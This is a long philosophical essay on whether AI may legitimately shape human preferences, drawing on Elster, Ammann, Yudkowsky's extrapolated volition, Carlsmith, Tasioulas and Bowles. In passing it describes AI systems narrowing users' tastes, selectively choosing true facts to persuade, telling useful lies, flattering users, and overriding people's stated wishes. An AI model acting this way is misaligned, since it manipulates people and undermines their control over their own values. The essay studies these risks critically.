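Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences shows that preferences can change in a suspect way without a manipulator. His example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them, without noticing that he has adjusted his preferences to his options. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster uses such cases against utilitarians who think that the right policy is the one that satisfies people's desires. If preferences adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so these utilitarians would have no basis for choosing between policies. It also seems wrong to say that the fox does just as well without the grapes.

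People can also adjust to their limits deliberately. A pianist who knows she will never be good enough for the concert hall may work at learning to love teaching. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it, although limited options explain this change too. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never satisfactorily explains how it differs from the fox's change. The fox's change cannot be objectionable just because it is unconscious, since people do not consciously decide to become hungry either, and hunger is not objectionable for that reason.

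Meta-preferences do not explain it any better. Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If a want were her own only when she approved of it, she would become freer by suppressing her resistance. But it is her wish to be obedient that looks suspect, because of how she acquired it.

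Colburn proposes another process test. An influence is covert if it could explain the person's preference only while hidden from them. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience want ice cream at the interval. If they learn about the frames, they may lose the desire or find some other reason to want ice cream. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. Likewise, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because he could not reach them. The pianist's case is not covert, because she knows exactly why she is trying to love teaching.

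Colburn proposes that a person decides for themselves only if they are not covertly influenced, and he leaves open whether this is sufficient. His test and Ammann's give mostly the same results for her cases, but they can differ about Finley.

| | Did they direct the change? | Could they stop or redirect it? | Could it have worked openly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elsa | At most the first steps | Hardly | Probably not |
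| Finley | Very little | Yes, unless the viewing became compulsive | Probably |
| The fox | No | Only if he noticed it | No |
| The pianist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Finley can say "the site kept showing me jazz and it turned out that I love it" and go on loving it. A brain operation would give the opposite result if the patient knew in advance how it would change their personality, because nothing would be hidden but the patient could not stop the change halfway. Openness may be the more useful requirement for an AI adviser that selects which true facts to mention. The resident hearing about the reservoir can always ask for more facts, but that helps her little if the adviser can predict that she won't. If it tells her that it chose these six facts because they would win her over, she has a reason to ask.

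Neither test should make every adapted preference suspect. Enoch, a philosopher who writes about consent under oppression, points out that people usually form preferences from a heavily restricted set of options, and that even the most privileged people adapt to limits. If adapting were enough to make a preference worthless, almost nobody's choices would deserve protection from interference. Enoch therefore looks for what distinguishes the objectionable cases.

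### Causing change and blocking it

The first of Ammann's two risks is that AI will cause illegitimate change. A system that predicts what people want can become more accurate by learning more about them or by making them want things that are easier to predict, and the second can happen without anyone intending it. She gives the example of an AI assistant that improves its predictions by narrowing someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries and never feel like trying anything new.

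Ammann takes the idea of measuring this power from Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who define a firm's "performative power" as its ability to change the behaviour of the people who use its algorithm. A commenter objects that systems need not push people towards being predictable. Most recommenders pick the item the user is most likely to click on next, and clickbait may make the user's later behaviour harder to predict. Any narrowing of tastes would then be an accident, as with many effects of television. Ammann replies that the pressure comes from prediction combined with the commercial setting, in which firms profit from predictable customers. Her test depends on how much control the user had, so the verdict is the same whether the narrowing is planned or accidental. But the distinction affects what to expect from more capable systems, since one that can plan ahead could pursue the change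 deliberately.

The second risk is that AI will block legitimate change. Here she draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who studies what happens when people adopt simple measures of what they value. The examples in his paper *Value Capture* include step counts, citation rates and grade averages. A student who wants to become wise starts aiming for good grades. Grades are useful for comparing students, but they also direct attention, and a student who attends only to grades is less likely to notice that something is missing, which makes the measure harder to correct.

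Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect by pursuing whatever people have already written down. Suppose a firm uses AI to screen job applications. A human recruiter might come across an unusual applicant and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. The AI would reject that applicant more reliably than the recruiter, and the firm would learn nothing. Similarly, if George asks his AI assistant to suggest a hobby and it works only from his existing values, he is less likely to discover anything that would change them.

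George gets what he wants, so it may not be obvious that he has been wronged. Ammann replies that people would call a society authoritarian if it systematically stopped its members from exploring new things to value. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

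Telling an AI to leave people's values alone cannot solve the problem, because it would commit the second wrong to avoid the first, much like the "reward lock-in" that Carroll and colleagues describe. An assistant influences George whether it suggests a jazz concert or never mentions jazz. Ammann hopes that AI could help people develop their own values, but she regards exploitation as the more immediate danger.

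### Fixed ends, a pill and a rope bridge

One commenter rejects the first premise, arguing that people by definition do not want to change their terminal values, the ones they hold as ends in themselves. On this view, when people's values seem to change, only their instrumental values, which serve as means to something else, have changed. The commenter thinks people should revise their opinions about how to organise society, for instance, but only to serve fixed values about how such opinions ought to change.

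Ammann considers a similar objection, that Garry, who has come to love poetry, may only have found a new way to get pleasure. In the same way, a man who likes chocolate might want a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolate, then stop wanting it when he learns that it is empty, while his love of chocolate stays the same. She replies that one can always invent a deeper value that hasn't changed. The man's love of chocolate serves his love of tasty food, which serves his love of pleasure, and so on. Such a theory fits whatever happens, so nobody could have used it to predict that Garry would come to love poetry and not jazz.

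The objection may not weaken Ammann's view much, even though her reply does not prove that people have no fixed values. The commenter admits that real people are not coherent enough to have unchanging terminal values. Their main example of a terminal value is also a value about how other values should change, which is close to what Ammann means by legitimacy. If everyone held such a value, her test would be one way of specifying it.

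Another commenter finds problems with several simpler tests. One test would treat any physical interference with the brain as an illegitimate cause of personality change. That rules out an iron bar through the skull, but it also rules out antidepressants. Another test would require the person to take the drug voluntarily, but someone might voluntarily take a pill without knowing that it would make them psychotic. The commenter then imagines that Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percentage point more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes him more willing to take the next. After 50 pills he has $50 million and is halfway to being a murderer, even though he chose every pill knowingly and could have refused any of them.

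This is a serious problem for Ammann's test, because the pills leave Gandhi able to stop but make him less willing to. He could sign a contract beforehand that limits him to five pills. But the man who has taken five may want a sixth and resent the contract, and the commenter does not know whether it would be legitimate to hold him to it. The test cannot just require people to remain willing to turn back, because Daniel is no longer willing to give up jazz either.

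Callard's account suggests a better reply. Daniel listened to jazz because he glimpsed something good in it, whereas Gandhi took the pills for money and saw nothing good in becoming a murderer. Gandhi chose each step but never aimed at the values he ended up with. This distinguishes the two men without relying on the fact that Gandhi's new values are worse. However, it also casts doubt on the change in someone who moves abroad for a higher salary and unexpectedly comes to love the country, which seems harmless. People therefore seem to judge Gandhi's case partly by where it leads.

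The opposite worry is that the test excludes good changes. A commenter compares some changes to crossing a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to stop in the middle. A person might want such a change now and still endorse it after learning everything relevant, even though they could not correct its course once it began. The commenter would call this change illegitimate but acceptable.

Ammann sees the appeal of this, but replies that nobody knows what a fully informed version of a person would endorse, and that there may be several such versions who disagree. She admits that her test will sometimes rule out good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the process let everybody back out. She accepts this loss because she fears much worse outcomes if people give up on legitimacy. A compromise seems possible for changes to one person. Someone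 about to have an operation cannot stop it under anaesthetic, but they can take their time beforehand, talk to former patients and refuse. If control before the irreversible step is enough, the operation passes the test, and so does having a child. The peace button still fails, because most of the people it would change would have no chance to refuse.

### Societies that cannot opt out

Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions, but her jazz cases concern individuals. If the test required every member of a society to be able to stop a change, hardly any social change would pass. Contraception altered attitudes to marriage even where many people opposed it. Those people could decline to use it, but they could not go on living in the earlier society. The 460 residents who voted against the AI budget are in a similar position.

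The alternative is to ask whether the society as a whole could slow, stop or redirect the change. This is more realistic, but it lets a majority control the change on behalf of people who object, so anyone applying the process test must still decide who belongs to "we".

Individuals can also have control that the group lacks. Suppose that every resident of the town is free to stop using the AI adviser. A resident who stops will still have neighbours, employers and councillors who use it, and will still live with the rules they vote for. The residents could escape these effects only by deciding together, and most of them would rely on the adviser's advice in making that decision.

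The difficulty gets worse over time. Children who grow up with the adviser will not remember the values it changed. They may have full legal power to dismiss it but see no reason to, like Gandhi after the fiftieth pill. Or, like Daniel, they may be content with a change that was good for them. A test of whether they could stop would give the same result in both cases.

These problems predate AI. One commenter on Ammann's posts points out that leaders have long stirred up aggressive nationalism for their own purposes, and suspects that employers taught people to value career success. Ammann agrees, and says that nobody can escape their local ideology and that people can only look for processes that sometimes push them beyond it. A society could, for example, introduce an AI adviser in only some towns. People in the other towns could then notice a shift that all the adviser's users had undergone,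 and describe it to those users while enough of them still cared to listen.

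## The view that present wants are the wrong standard

Ammann's test concerns how a want arose, but a want that passes it can still rest on a mistake. A resident of the town might have come to support the AI budget slowly, openly and by her own choice, because she believes it will lower her taxes. Even if it will raise them, the test gives no reason to discount her vote. Some thinkers would therefore use a standard other than what she wants now. Defenders of idealised preferences consider what she would want if she were better informed. Others deny that preferences of any kind are basic, and look to the reasons, norms and values behind them.

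### What Fred would want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. He proposes that a superintelligent AI start by working out a volition of this kind for all of humanity and acting on it.

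The AI would predict what people would want under four conditions. They would know more, as Fred would if he knew about box B. They would think faster, like someone who spends an extra week on a plan and finds a simpler one. They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI can see that he is acting out of hatred, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI does not count it among his wishes. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", so the AI must also predict how they would influence one another.

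Such predictions can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky names three things to measure. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. A Fred who knows about box B is very close to the present Fred. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, he would need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and by then he may have rejected much of what he believes now.

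The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky would weigh wishes by how strong and settled they are as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess.

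Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point from which the AI would ask what humanity wanted instead. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference entry, restricts the proposal to an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. The proposal still suggests how to read the town's vote, though it gives no instructions for a present-day chatbot or a town council. The resident who is wrong about her taxes resembles Fred, and her vote doesn't match her volition. A resident who voted no because he thinks citizens should govern themselves may have made no mistake that information could correct.

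### Many possible ends of reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been drawn to the more general view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. But he doubts that idealisation can supply a single authoritative standard.

Fred's case is easy because he wants the diamond throughout, and the new fact only changes how he should get it. Likewise, an AI with "maximise paperclips" written into its code could learn any number of new facts and its goal would stay the same. Human beings have no such fixed goal. Their desires, intuitions and habits conflict with one another, and idealisation has to produce a coherent set of values from them. On this view, a person's true values are whatever the method of idealising produces, so nobody can check the method by asking whether it preserved them.

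Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. Before reading it, she might call it brainwashing, and afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. A standard of full information seems to require her to read it, but does not settle which of her two opinions is right. Two versions of her who had each read every book ever written could still disagree because one of them read the novel first.

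Someone therefore has to choose a method of reflection, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing. The facts alone do not determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, or whether it is better to decide when calm than when passionate. The person's present views about how to reflect do not settle the matter either, because people are often torn about that too. Relying on those views also lets meta-preferences overrule other preferences without explaining why they should, which looks worse in light of Friedman's woman who wishes she were more obedient. The remaining option is to use whatever method the idealised person would approve. That is circular, like asking a group to pick its voting system by using the best voting system. It is also too weak a test, because a successfully brainwashed person would approve of the brainwashing.

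This view is harder to defend when the idealized self is very different from the present one. Carlsmith imagines himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, wanting to fill the world with microscopic mirrors that reflect light in complicated patterns. This being says that the appeal is "kind of like happiness" but cannot explain it further. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. By assumption, he would agree about the mirrors if he became the larger being, but it is not clear why that should matter to him now. Conitzer's question about what ants would want if they understood physics has the same difficulty.

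A defender can hope that most reasonable methods of idealising a person's wants give the same result. Even partial agreement would be useful. Hardly any plausible idealised version of a person wants to spend their life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for them, even if the versions disagree about much else. Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. However, the programmers must choose a method of extrapolation before anyone can see where those wishes agree, and a different method might find agreement elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that this choice could have huge effects. He hopes that the AI would improve a decent first method, and he would be content with any of several good outcomes.

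Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealised selves as advisers whose advice isn't binding. A person can consult many of them but must decide which to listen to, and that decision partly creates the values that the reflection was meant to discover. This view keeps most of what is attractive in Fred's case, but gives up the claim that an AI could work out a person's values for them.

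### A "we" that has not yet formed

If people's idealised wants diverge, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open until they decide. That works for decisions that can wait, but a town needs a budget every year. If the residents' extrapolated wishes split, the existing arrangement will continue by default. Requiring more agreement to make a change than to prevent one also favours existing arrangements. While writing, Yudkowsky worried that requiring so much agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, and he decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting design.

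He would include every living human at the start. His reason is that if terrorists were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, he would advise them to include everyone. He thinks they would have to give him the same advice, since they know he would never agree to include only their side. The argument persuades only people who are willing to look for a rule their opponents could accept. It also leaves the programmers to choose the initial members. The extrapolated majority could later decide to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, for example, but it would be a majority of the group the programmers chose.

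Giving each individual their own extrapolated wish would avoid the need for agreement. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because it would fix the rules for how individuals affect one another before anyone could reconsider them, whereas a collective procedure could later choose individualism. He also thinks it would treat infants strangely, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old amounts to a wish to become an adult human. That expectation comes from genes and parents, so an AI that consulted only the infant might turn it into something else. Yudkowsky would let other people's wishes count in the case of infants, and he admits that this risks a tyranny of the majority.

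His fourth condition raises a further problem for collective identity. The townspeople might reach one agreement after twenty imagined years of discussion among themselves, and a different one after twenty years of discussion with the whole country. In both cases, the group that agrees exists only in the AI's prediction. The actual residents have not had those conversations and may not regard the outcome as their decision. Even a perfect prediction would leave out the shared history that would make the result theirs, because people can come to see themselves as a group while they work out together what they want.

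### The case against preferences as the basis

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the problem starts earlier, when AI designers make satisfying people's preferences the goal. They criticize four assumptions, most of which they find in both the theory and practice of alignment.

| Assumption | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible | They make systematic errors, and they construct preferences from reasons and values | Model those reasons and values, along with the limits of human thinking |
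| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality does not require this, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable | Build systems that are consistent within a task, or that reason about which preferences are acceptable |
| An AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences | A person's preferences change, and they conflict between contexts | Hold the AI to the standards of its task, or to the ideal of a good assistant |
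| An AI aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences | The total may not track what is good or acceptable, and people may gain by misreporting | Let those affected agree on norms for each system |

Engineers often put the first assumption in a standard mathematical form, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, the person picks it 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when β is 1, and 95 per cent when β is 3. The model treats mistakes as random, but people make many mistakes in a consistent direction, for instance by reacting more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain.

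The same choices also fit an absurd story in which the person wants the opposite and reliably picks what they want least, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler models of human decisions cannot rule out such stories. Anyone who infers wants from behaviour must therefore first assume something about what people are like.

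Under the alternative, a tutoring system would be held to the standards of good tutoring, even when a pupil would prefer to be given the answers. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant. People know something about how a good human assistant would respond to Alice's two contradictory instructions about fast food, for example by reminding her of the first before placing the order. They may still disagree about whether to place it.

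This approach depends less on a single "we" than Yudkowsky's does. Patients and doctors could settle the norms for a diagnostic system without first agreeing on a ranking of everything humanity cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems with different norms, each negotiated by all the relevant stakeholders. Someone must still decide who the stakeholders are, and the people who work in the town but live elsewhere have the same complaint as before if they are left out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their work as a broad review that does not aim to prove any single thesis decisively.

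### Reasons, participation and aspirations

If preferences leave out too much, designers need another standard. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces how information about what people care about gets lost as it passes between institutions. A person wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system records engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Some information is lost even at the first step, because someone who puts career before relationships produces the same record whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others.

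Economists and philosophers have tried to repair this by "laundering" preferences, or discarding those that come from ignorance, bias or addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that one cannot tell from a preference ranking how much information is enough or which choices count as addicted. Whoever does the laundering has to bring in a view about what is good for people. Carlsmith's objection is similar, but he was criticising an account of what is valuable rather than a tool for designing institutions.

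Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people hold a value and how it relates to others. A preference ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, as if this were only a difference in taste. A thicker record would show that one group cares about finding the truth and the other about human dignity, which gives them reasons to debate. Such models would also restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. They are meant to distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from a drift caused by outside pressure. This test relies on idealised preferences, so it again raises the question of which reflection to trust. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

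Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues against using preferences as the standard of right action. He reads the computer scientist Stuart Russell as holding that the right act is the one that best satisfies human preferences overall. He objects that this view would justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators wanted to watch. He also points out that many preferences result from prejudice or from adaptation to oppression. Tasioulas thinks ethics is largely about what people's preferences should be, so it cannot take their existing preferences as final.

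He proposes several values that can conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery, yet there may be no single best career for them. He also cares how decisions are made. A cancer patient may not mind whether a machine or a doctor makes the diagnosis if it is accurate. But a defendant whom a robot judge sends to prison loses something even if the sentence is fair, because the judge is not a fellow citizen who can be held to account. He rejects theories that identify well-being with an end state such as pleasure, since a government could produce that by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks a good life consists largely in successfully pursuing worthwhile things.

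The drug is also an objection to judging the town's AI by whether it makes residents happier. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a pill that would erase a man's love of his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and replace it with simple desires that are easier to satisfy. If only his lifetime satisfaction matters, and the pill increases it, he should take it. Many people think taking it would make him worse off if he does not want it. An AI that could change what people enjoy could raise their satisfaction in many such ways, so a standard based on satisfaction gives even less protection than one based on present wants.

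On Tasioulas's view, people would lose something if an AI ran their community's budget, even if it did the job well, because taking part in decisions affirms their status as free and equal members of the community. He cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. If the standard is what people currently want, this result is a reason to replace them, but Tasioulas takes it as a sign of disillusionment with democracy.

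*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a workshop paper, rejects existing preferences most forcefully and urges developers to align AI with what people aspire to. Users say they want an honest and accurate assistant, but when they rate its answers, they reward it for agreeing with them. The paper proposes that AI systems should try to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that no local preference could override this minimum. Above it, they should adapt to different cultures, for instance on how far adult children should support their parents.

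The survey evidence for this view varies in strength. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable, which shows tolerance of bribery. Kazeev and Phan also report that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. This is weaker evidence, because people who agree may hate the practice. They are describing how they think the system works, and an AI that served their preferences might well help to reform it.

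### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who appeals to something other than people's present wants risks telling them that they do not know their own minds. Yudkowsky raises this danger himself. He says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests, and that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer should stand. People predict one another badly and are too eager to interfere for others' good.

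Yudkowsky would not hold a powerful AI to the same rule. He thinks a genie has not helped Fred if it warns him that his wish is dangerous and then grants it because he tells it to stop arguing. He also points out that the AI would extrapolate people's wish not to be overruled along with their other wishes. If people would reject the whole scheme on reflection, it should replace itself or shut down. This is a good answer to the objection that the proposal ignores the value of running one's own life, but it is weaker against doubts about the AI, because only the AI can report what people would reject. Whether such hypothetical agreement could count as consent is also disputed.

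An outside check would help, and Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from the present could stop a disastrous AI, but could also veto moral progress that people today cannot recognise. He leaves open whether there should be a judge. The case for one seems stronger than he allows, because a wrongly blocked improvement can often come later, while a disaster may be permanent.

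Those who appeal to norms and aspirations face the charge in another form. Kazeev and Phan describe a "paternalism loophole" in their own position. An AI judged by results would discover that some lies are useful. Exaggerating a treatment's chances may keep a patient taking it, and leaving out the good points of a doomed business plan may get its owner to drop it. They therefore require the AI to be honest, however great the benefit of deceiving. They still allow it to choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest clinician does. It is unclear whether this would permit the adviser who picks six of twenty true facts about a reservoir.

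Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a different defence. The people subject to a norm would help to make it, so nobody would have to speak for a hypothetical better version of anyone. Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators with bad values may agree on bad norms, noting that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They want some commitments to hold whatever the negotiators say. They answer the complaint that those commitments are Western by arguing that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, while opinions about gender roles can be checked only against other opinions. They concede that choosing such benchmarks is itself part of a tradition.

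Perhaps the best reply to all of them is that serving present wants isn't neutral either. A company that trains its system on clicks has decided to count a user's impulse to click and ignore the same user's wish to be asleep. In either case someone judges which wants matter, and that judgement is easier to contest when it is written down. But the need for some judgement doesn't entitle anyone to override the objections of the person concerned, and on that point Yudkowsky's rule for friends seems right for any AI whose predictions people cannot check.

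### Whether these standards are harder to reshape

If AI can change what people want, it may also be able to change the idealised preferences that are supposed to replace their wants as the standard. Idealised preferences start from actual people, so whether AI can change them depends on whether reflection cancels its influence. Suppose an adviser raises a resident's support for the AI budget by 40 points out of 100. If reflection removes nine-tenths of any difference in starting points, her idealised support rises by only 4 points. If reflection depends heavily on where it begins, as in the case of the novel, it could preserve all 40 points or even add to them. If reflection brought people to similar views wherever they started, that would answer much of Carlsmith's worry and also protect people from manipulation. Nobody has shown that this happens, and an experiment could test only modest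 amounts of reflection.

Norms are partly protected from AI influence because many people hold them in public. An AI tutor can persuade one pupil in private to prefer easy answers, but it cannot change what counts as good teaching without affecting teachers, parents and examiners. This protection weakens if they all take advice from the same system, and Byrnes's worry about gradual drift applies to norms. Companies that invite public input into their AI's rules might then be consulting people whose views the AI had already influenced. Edelman and colleagues complain that democratic regulation takes years or decades to respond to new technology, and they want renegotiation to be much quicker. But norms are hard for an AI to reshape partly because they change slowly, so faster renegotiation would need some other safeguard.

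Aspirations are a less secure standard if they are just what people say when asked, since the wording of a question can change the answer. Kazeev and Phan avoid some of this problem by using external benchmarks. For example, an AI cannot make a false forecast of a reservoir's water level come true by persuading everyone to believe it. Other parts of their standard are more exposed to an AI's influence. They let the user's goal determine what counts as a competent answer, so a tutor that got its pupils to care about grades instead of understanding could score very well. They also accept, as a practical compromise, a standard of honesty somewhat above that of the surrounding society. They say external benchmarks fix the direction of this standard and only its strictness varies, but an AI that made society less honest could make its own standard less strict.

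The factual parts of these standards are the hardest to influence, but they do not determine what to aim for. The reservoir's capacity, its cost and the number of houses it would flood stay the same whatever the residents come to feel. The residents' views on whether the water is worth the loss of the valley depend on what they value, and an adviser could still change those views.

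## The view that liberal institutions can absorb the change

Someone has to apply the standards meant to replace people's present wants, and people will disagree about who should. Liberals would leave that question to institutions that let people contest one another's answers. On this view, AI is the latest of many things that have shaped what people want. Votes, contracts and rights survived the earlier ones, so they can probably survive AI too.

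### Wants that markets and schools helped to make

Economists have usually assumed that preferences are exogenous, meaning that they form outside the economy and are unaffected by it. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles traces this assumption to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. Bowles surveyed research from several disciplines and concluded that it strongly suggests the assumption is wrong. Economic institutions affect whom people meet, what tasks they do and who brings up their children, and these in turn affect what people come to want, a process he compares to acquiring an accent.

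People can change their behaviour without changing their preferences. An employee who takes orders only to keep her job may still want what she wanted before. If she also becomes more submissive outside work, her preferences have probably changed. Robert Karasek found something like this among Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design. Workers whose jobs had become more passive also became more passive in their leisure and politics, while those with more active jobs became more active.

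Schools may have a similar effect. Bowles cites the philosopher Ernest Gellner, who argued that as markets grew, people had to be able to deal with strangers in a standard language, so families handed their children over to professional teachers. Bowles also compares two studies from the early 1970s, one of high school grades and one of supervisors' ratings at work. Teachers and supervisors favoured the same traits, such as dependability and punctuality, and both marked people down for being creative or independent. The studies did not show that schools produce the traits they reward, and Bowles admits that little of the evidence in his survey would convince a confirmed sceptic.

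The survey still contains the best argument for continuity. Generations of voters got many of their wants from employers, teachers and advertisers. If that made their votes and purchases worthless as evidence of what is good for them, the problem is much older than AI. Yet people who grew up under these influences later reformed the schools and regulated the employers. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain what it changes.

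Bowles himself, however, concludes that if a policy changes people's preferences, nobody can coherently evaluate it without taking that change into account, and he thinks this gives rise to a kind of market failure. His evidence suggests that outside influence on what people want is normal, but it can still be harmful.

### Whether liberal societies use up the values they need

The continuity view would fail if liberal institutions gradually destroyed the habits they rely on. Lenders need borrowers who mostly tell the truth, and governments need citizens who pay taxes without constant supervision. Critics from Edmund Burke onwards have claimed that these virtues come from family and religion, which markets wear away. Bowles (2011), in *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?*, tests whether people in liberal societies show less civic virtue than people elsewhere, as this claim implies.

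He uses an experiment that other researchers ran with university students in fifteen places. Each student received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplied and shared out equally. If five people play and the pot doubles, a player gets back only two-fifths of what she puts in, but the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. After each round, players could pay to fine one another. Average contributions were highest in Boston and Copenhagen, while Athens, Riyadh and the Russian city of Samara were among the five lowest. Contributions correlated with measures of the rule of law (0.53) and social equality (0.65).

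The difference came from the fines. Without them, students in Samara gave more than students in Boston. Stingy players in Boston gave more after being fined. In several of the low-contributing places, however, players often fined the generous, and fining stingy players did little to change their behaviour. Bowles suggests that people in liberal societies are used to accepting discipline from strangers, such as teachers and judges, and so see a fine as fair criticism where others might see an insult.

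He also thinks that courts make it safer to trust people. In his example, two strangers can trade honestly or cheat. An honest trader gets 4 from an honest partner and 0 from a cheat, while a cheat gets 3 from an honest partner and 2 from another cheat. Trading honestly is the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. If courts limit the damage so that the victim gets 1 and the cheat gets only 2, that threshold falls to one-third.

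Correlations across fifteen groups of students cannot show that liberal institutions cause civic virtue, but they are evidence against the claim that those institutions use it up. If Bowles is right about the mechanism, AI would threaten civic habits mainly by replacing dealings with strangers, for example if children learned everything from an adaptive personal tutor.

### The case for liberalism forever

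Goldstein and Salib extend the argument to a future with far more capable AI and settlements in space. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism, including pressure on wages and the concentration of capital. He projected these trends forward and predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. But wages rose, and democracies built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil. Nobody in Marx's time could have predicted the details, such as a coal miner's descendants working as ultrasound technicians. Goldstein and Salib think liberal institutions find solutions no one can foresee, and will keep doing so as AI advances.

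Their case for markets relies partly on Friedrich Hayek's argument that much economic knowledge is tacit. People often cannot say how much they would pay for a shorter commute, but they reveal it when they choose between flats at different prices. On a stronger version of the argument, the information does not exist until someone faces the prices and chooses. An AI planner might process information better than a market, but it would still need a way to get this information from people. The stronger version also fits the evidence that many people have no settled attitude until someone asks them a question. It makes markets harder to replace, but it also implies that whoever arranges the options helps to form the preference.

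Goldstein and Salib also expect some of the standard arguments for democracy to weaken. For example, pooling voters' judgements will matter less if technology makes individual predictions very accurate. They put more weight on error correction. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government, even if they could not have recognised the best policy in advance. Error correction becomes more valuable when the future is less certain and when a bad ruler might live for centuries.

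Goldstein and Salib say little about AI changing what human voters want. Their most relevant passage is about moral progress. They argue that people who dislike a moral truth can avoid hearing it only by keeping away from others, which has drawbacks, and that those who go out to spread their own views risk being persuaded in turn. They conclude that debate favours progress if "open exchange tends toward truth rather than mere memetic fitness", where memetic fitness is an idea's ability to spread. They do not argue that this condition will hold once AI takes part in the exchange.

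They also discuss an AI that reflects on ethics for the equivalent of millions of years and reaches conclusions people reject. Their liberal answer is to let it argue for its ideas in public but give it no special power to impose them. They suspect it would struggle to convince people. This approach avoids the paternalism of Yudkowsky's proposal, but it depends on persuasion remaining difficult, because an AI that could talk people into anything would not need formal power.

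On membership, Goldstein and Salib suggest that AIs built to do a particular person's bidding might get no vote, because their vote would duplicate their owner's. AIs with preferences of their own might share a capped fraction of the total vote. A constitution would have to protect such rules from ordinary majorities. Goldstein and Salib leave open which rule is best.

### When rival advisers check one another

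One of the proposals they count as liberal comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggests giving citizens superintelligent AI advisers to strengthen them against the government. If several companies supply these advisers, each has a reason to expose the others' mistakes, as rival newspapers do. The resident who has heard six facts in favour of the reservoir can ask a second adviser what the first one left out, so she no longer depends on any single adviser being honest.

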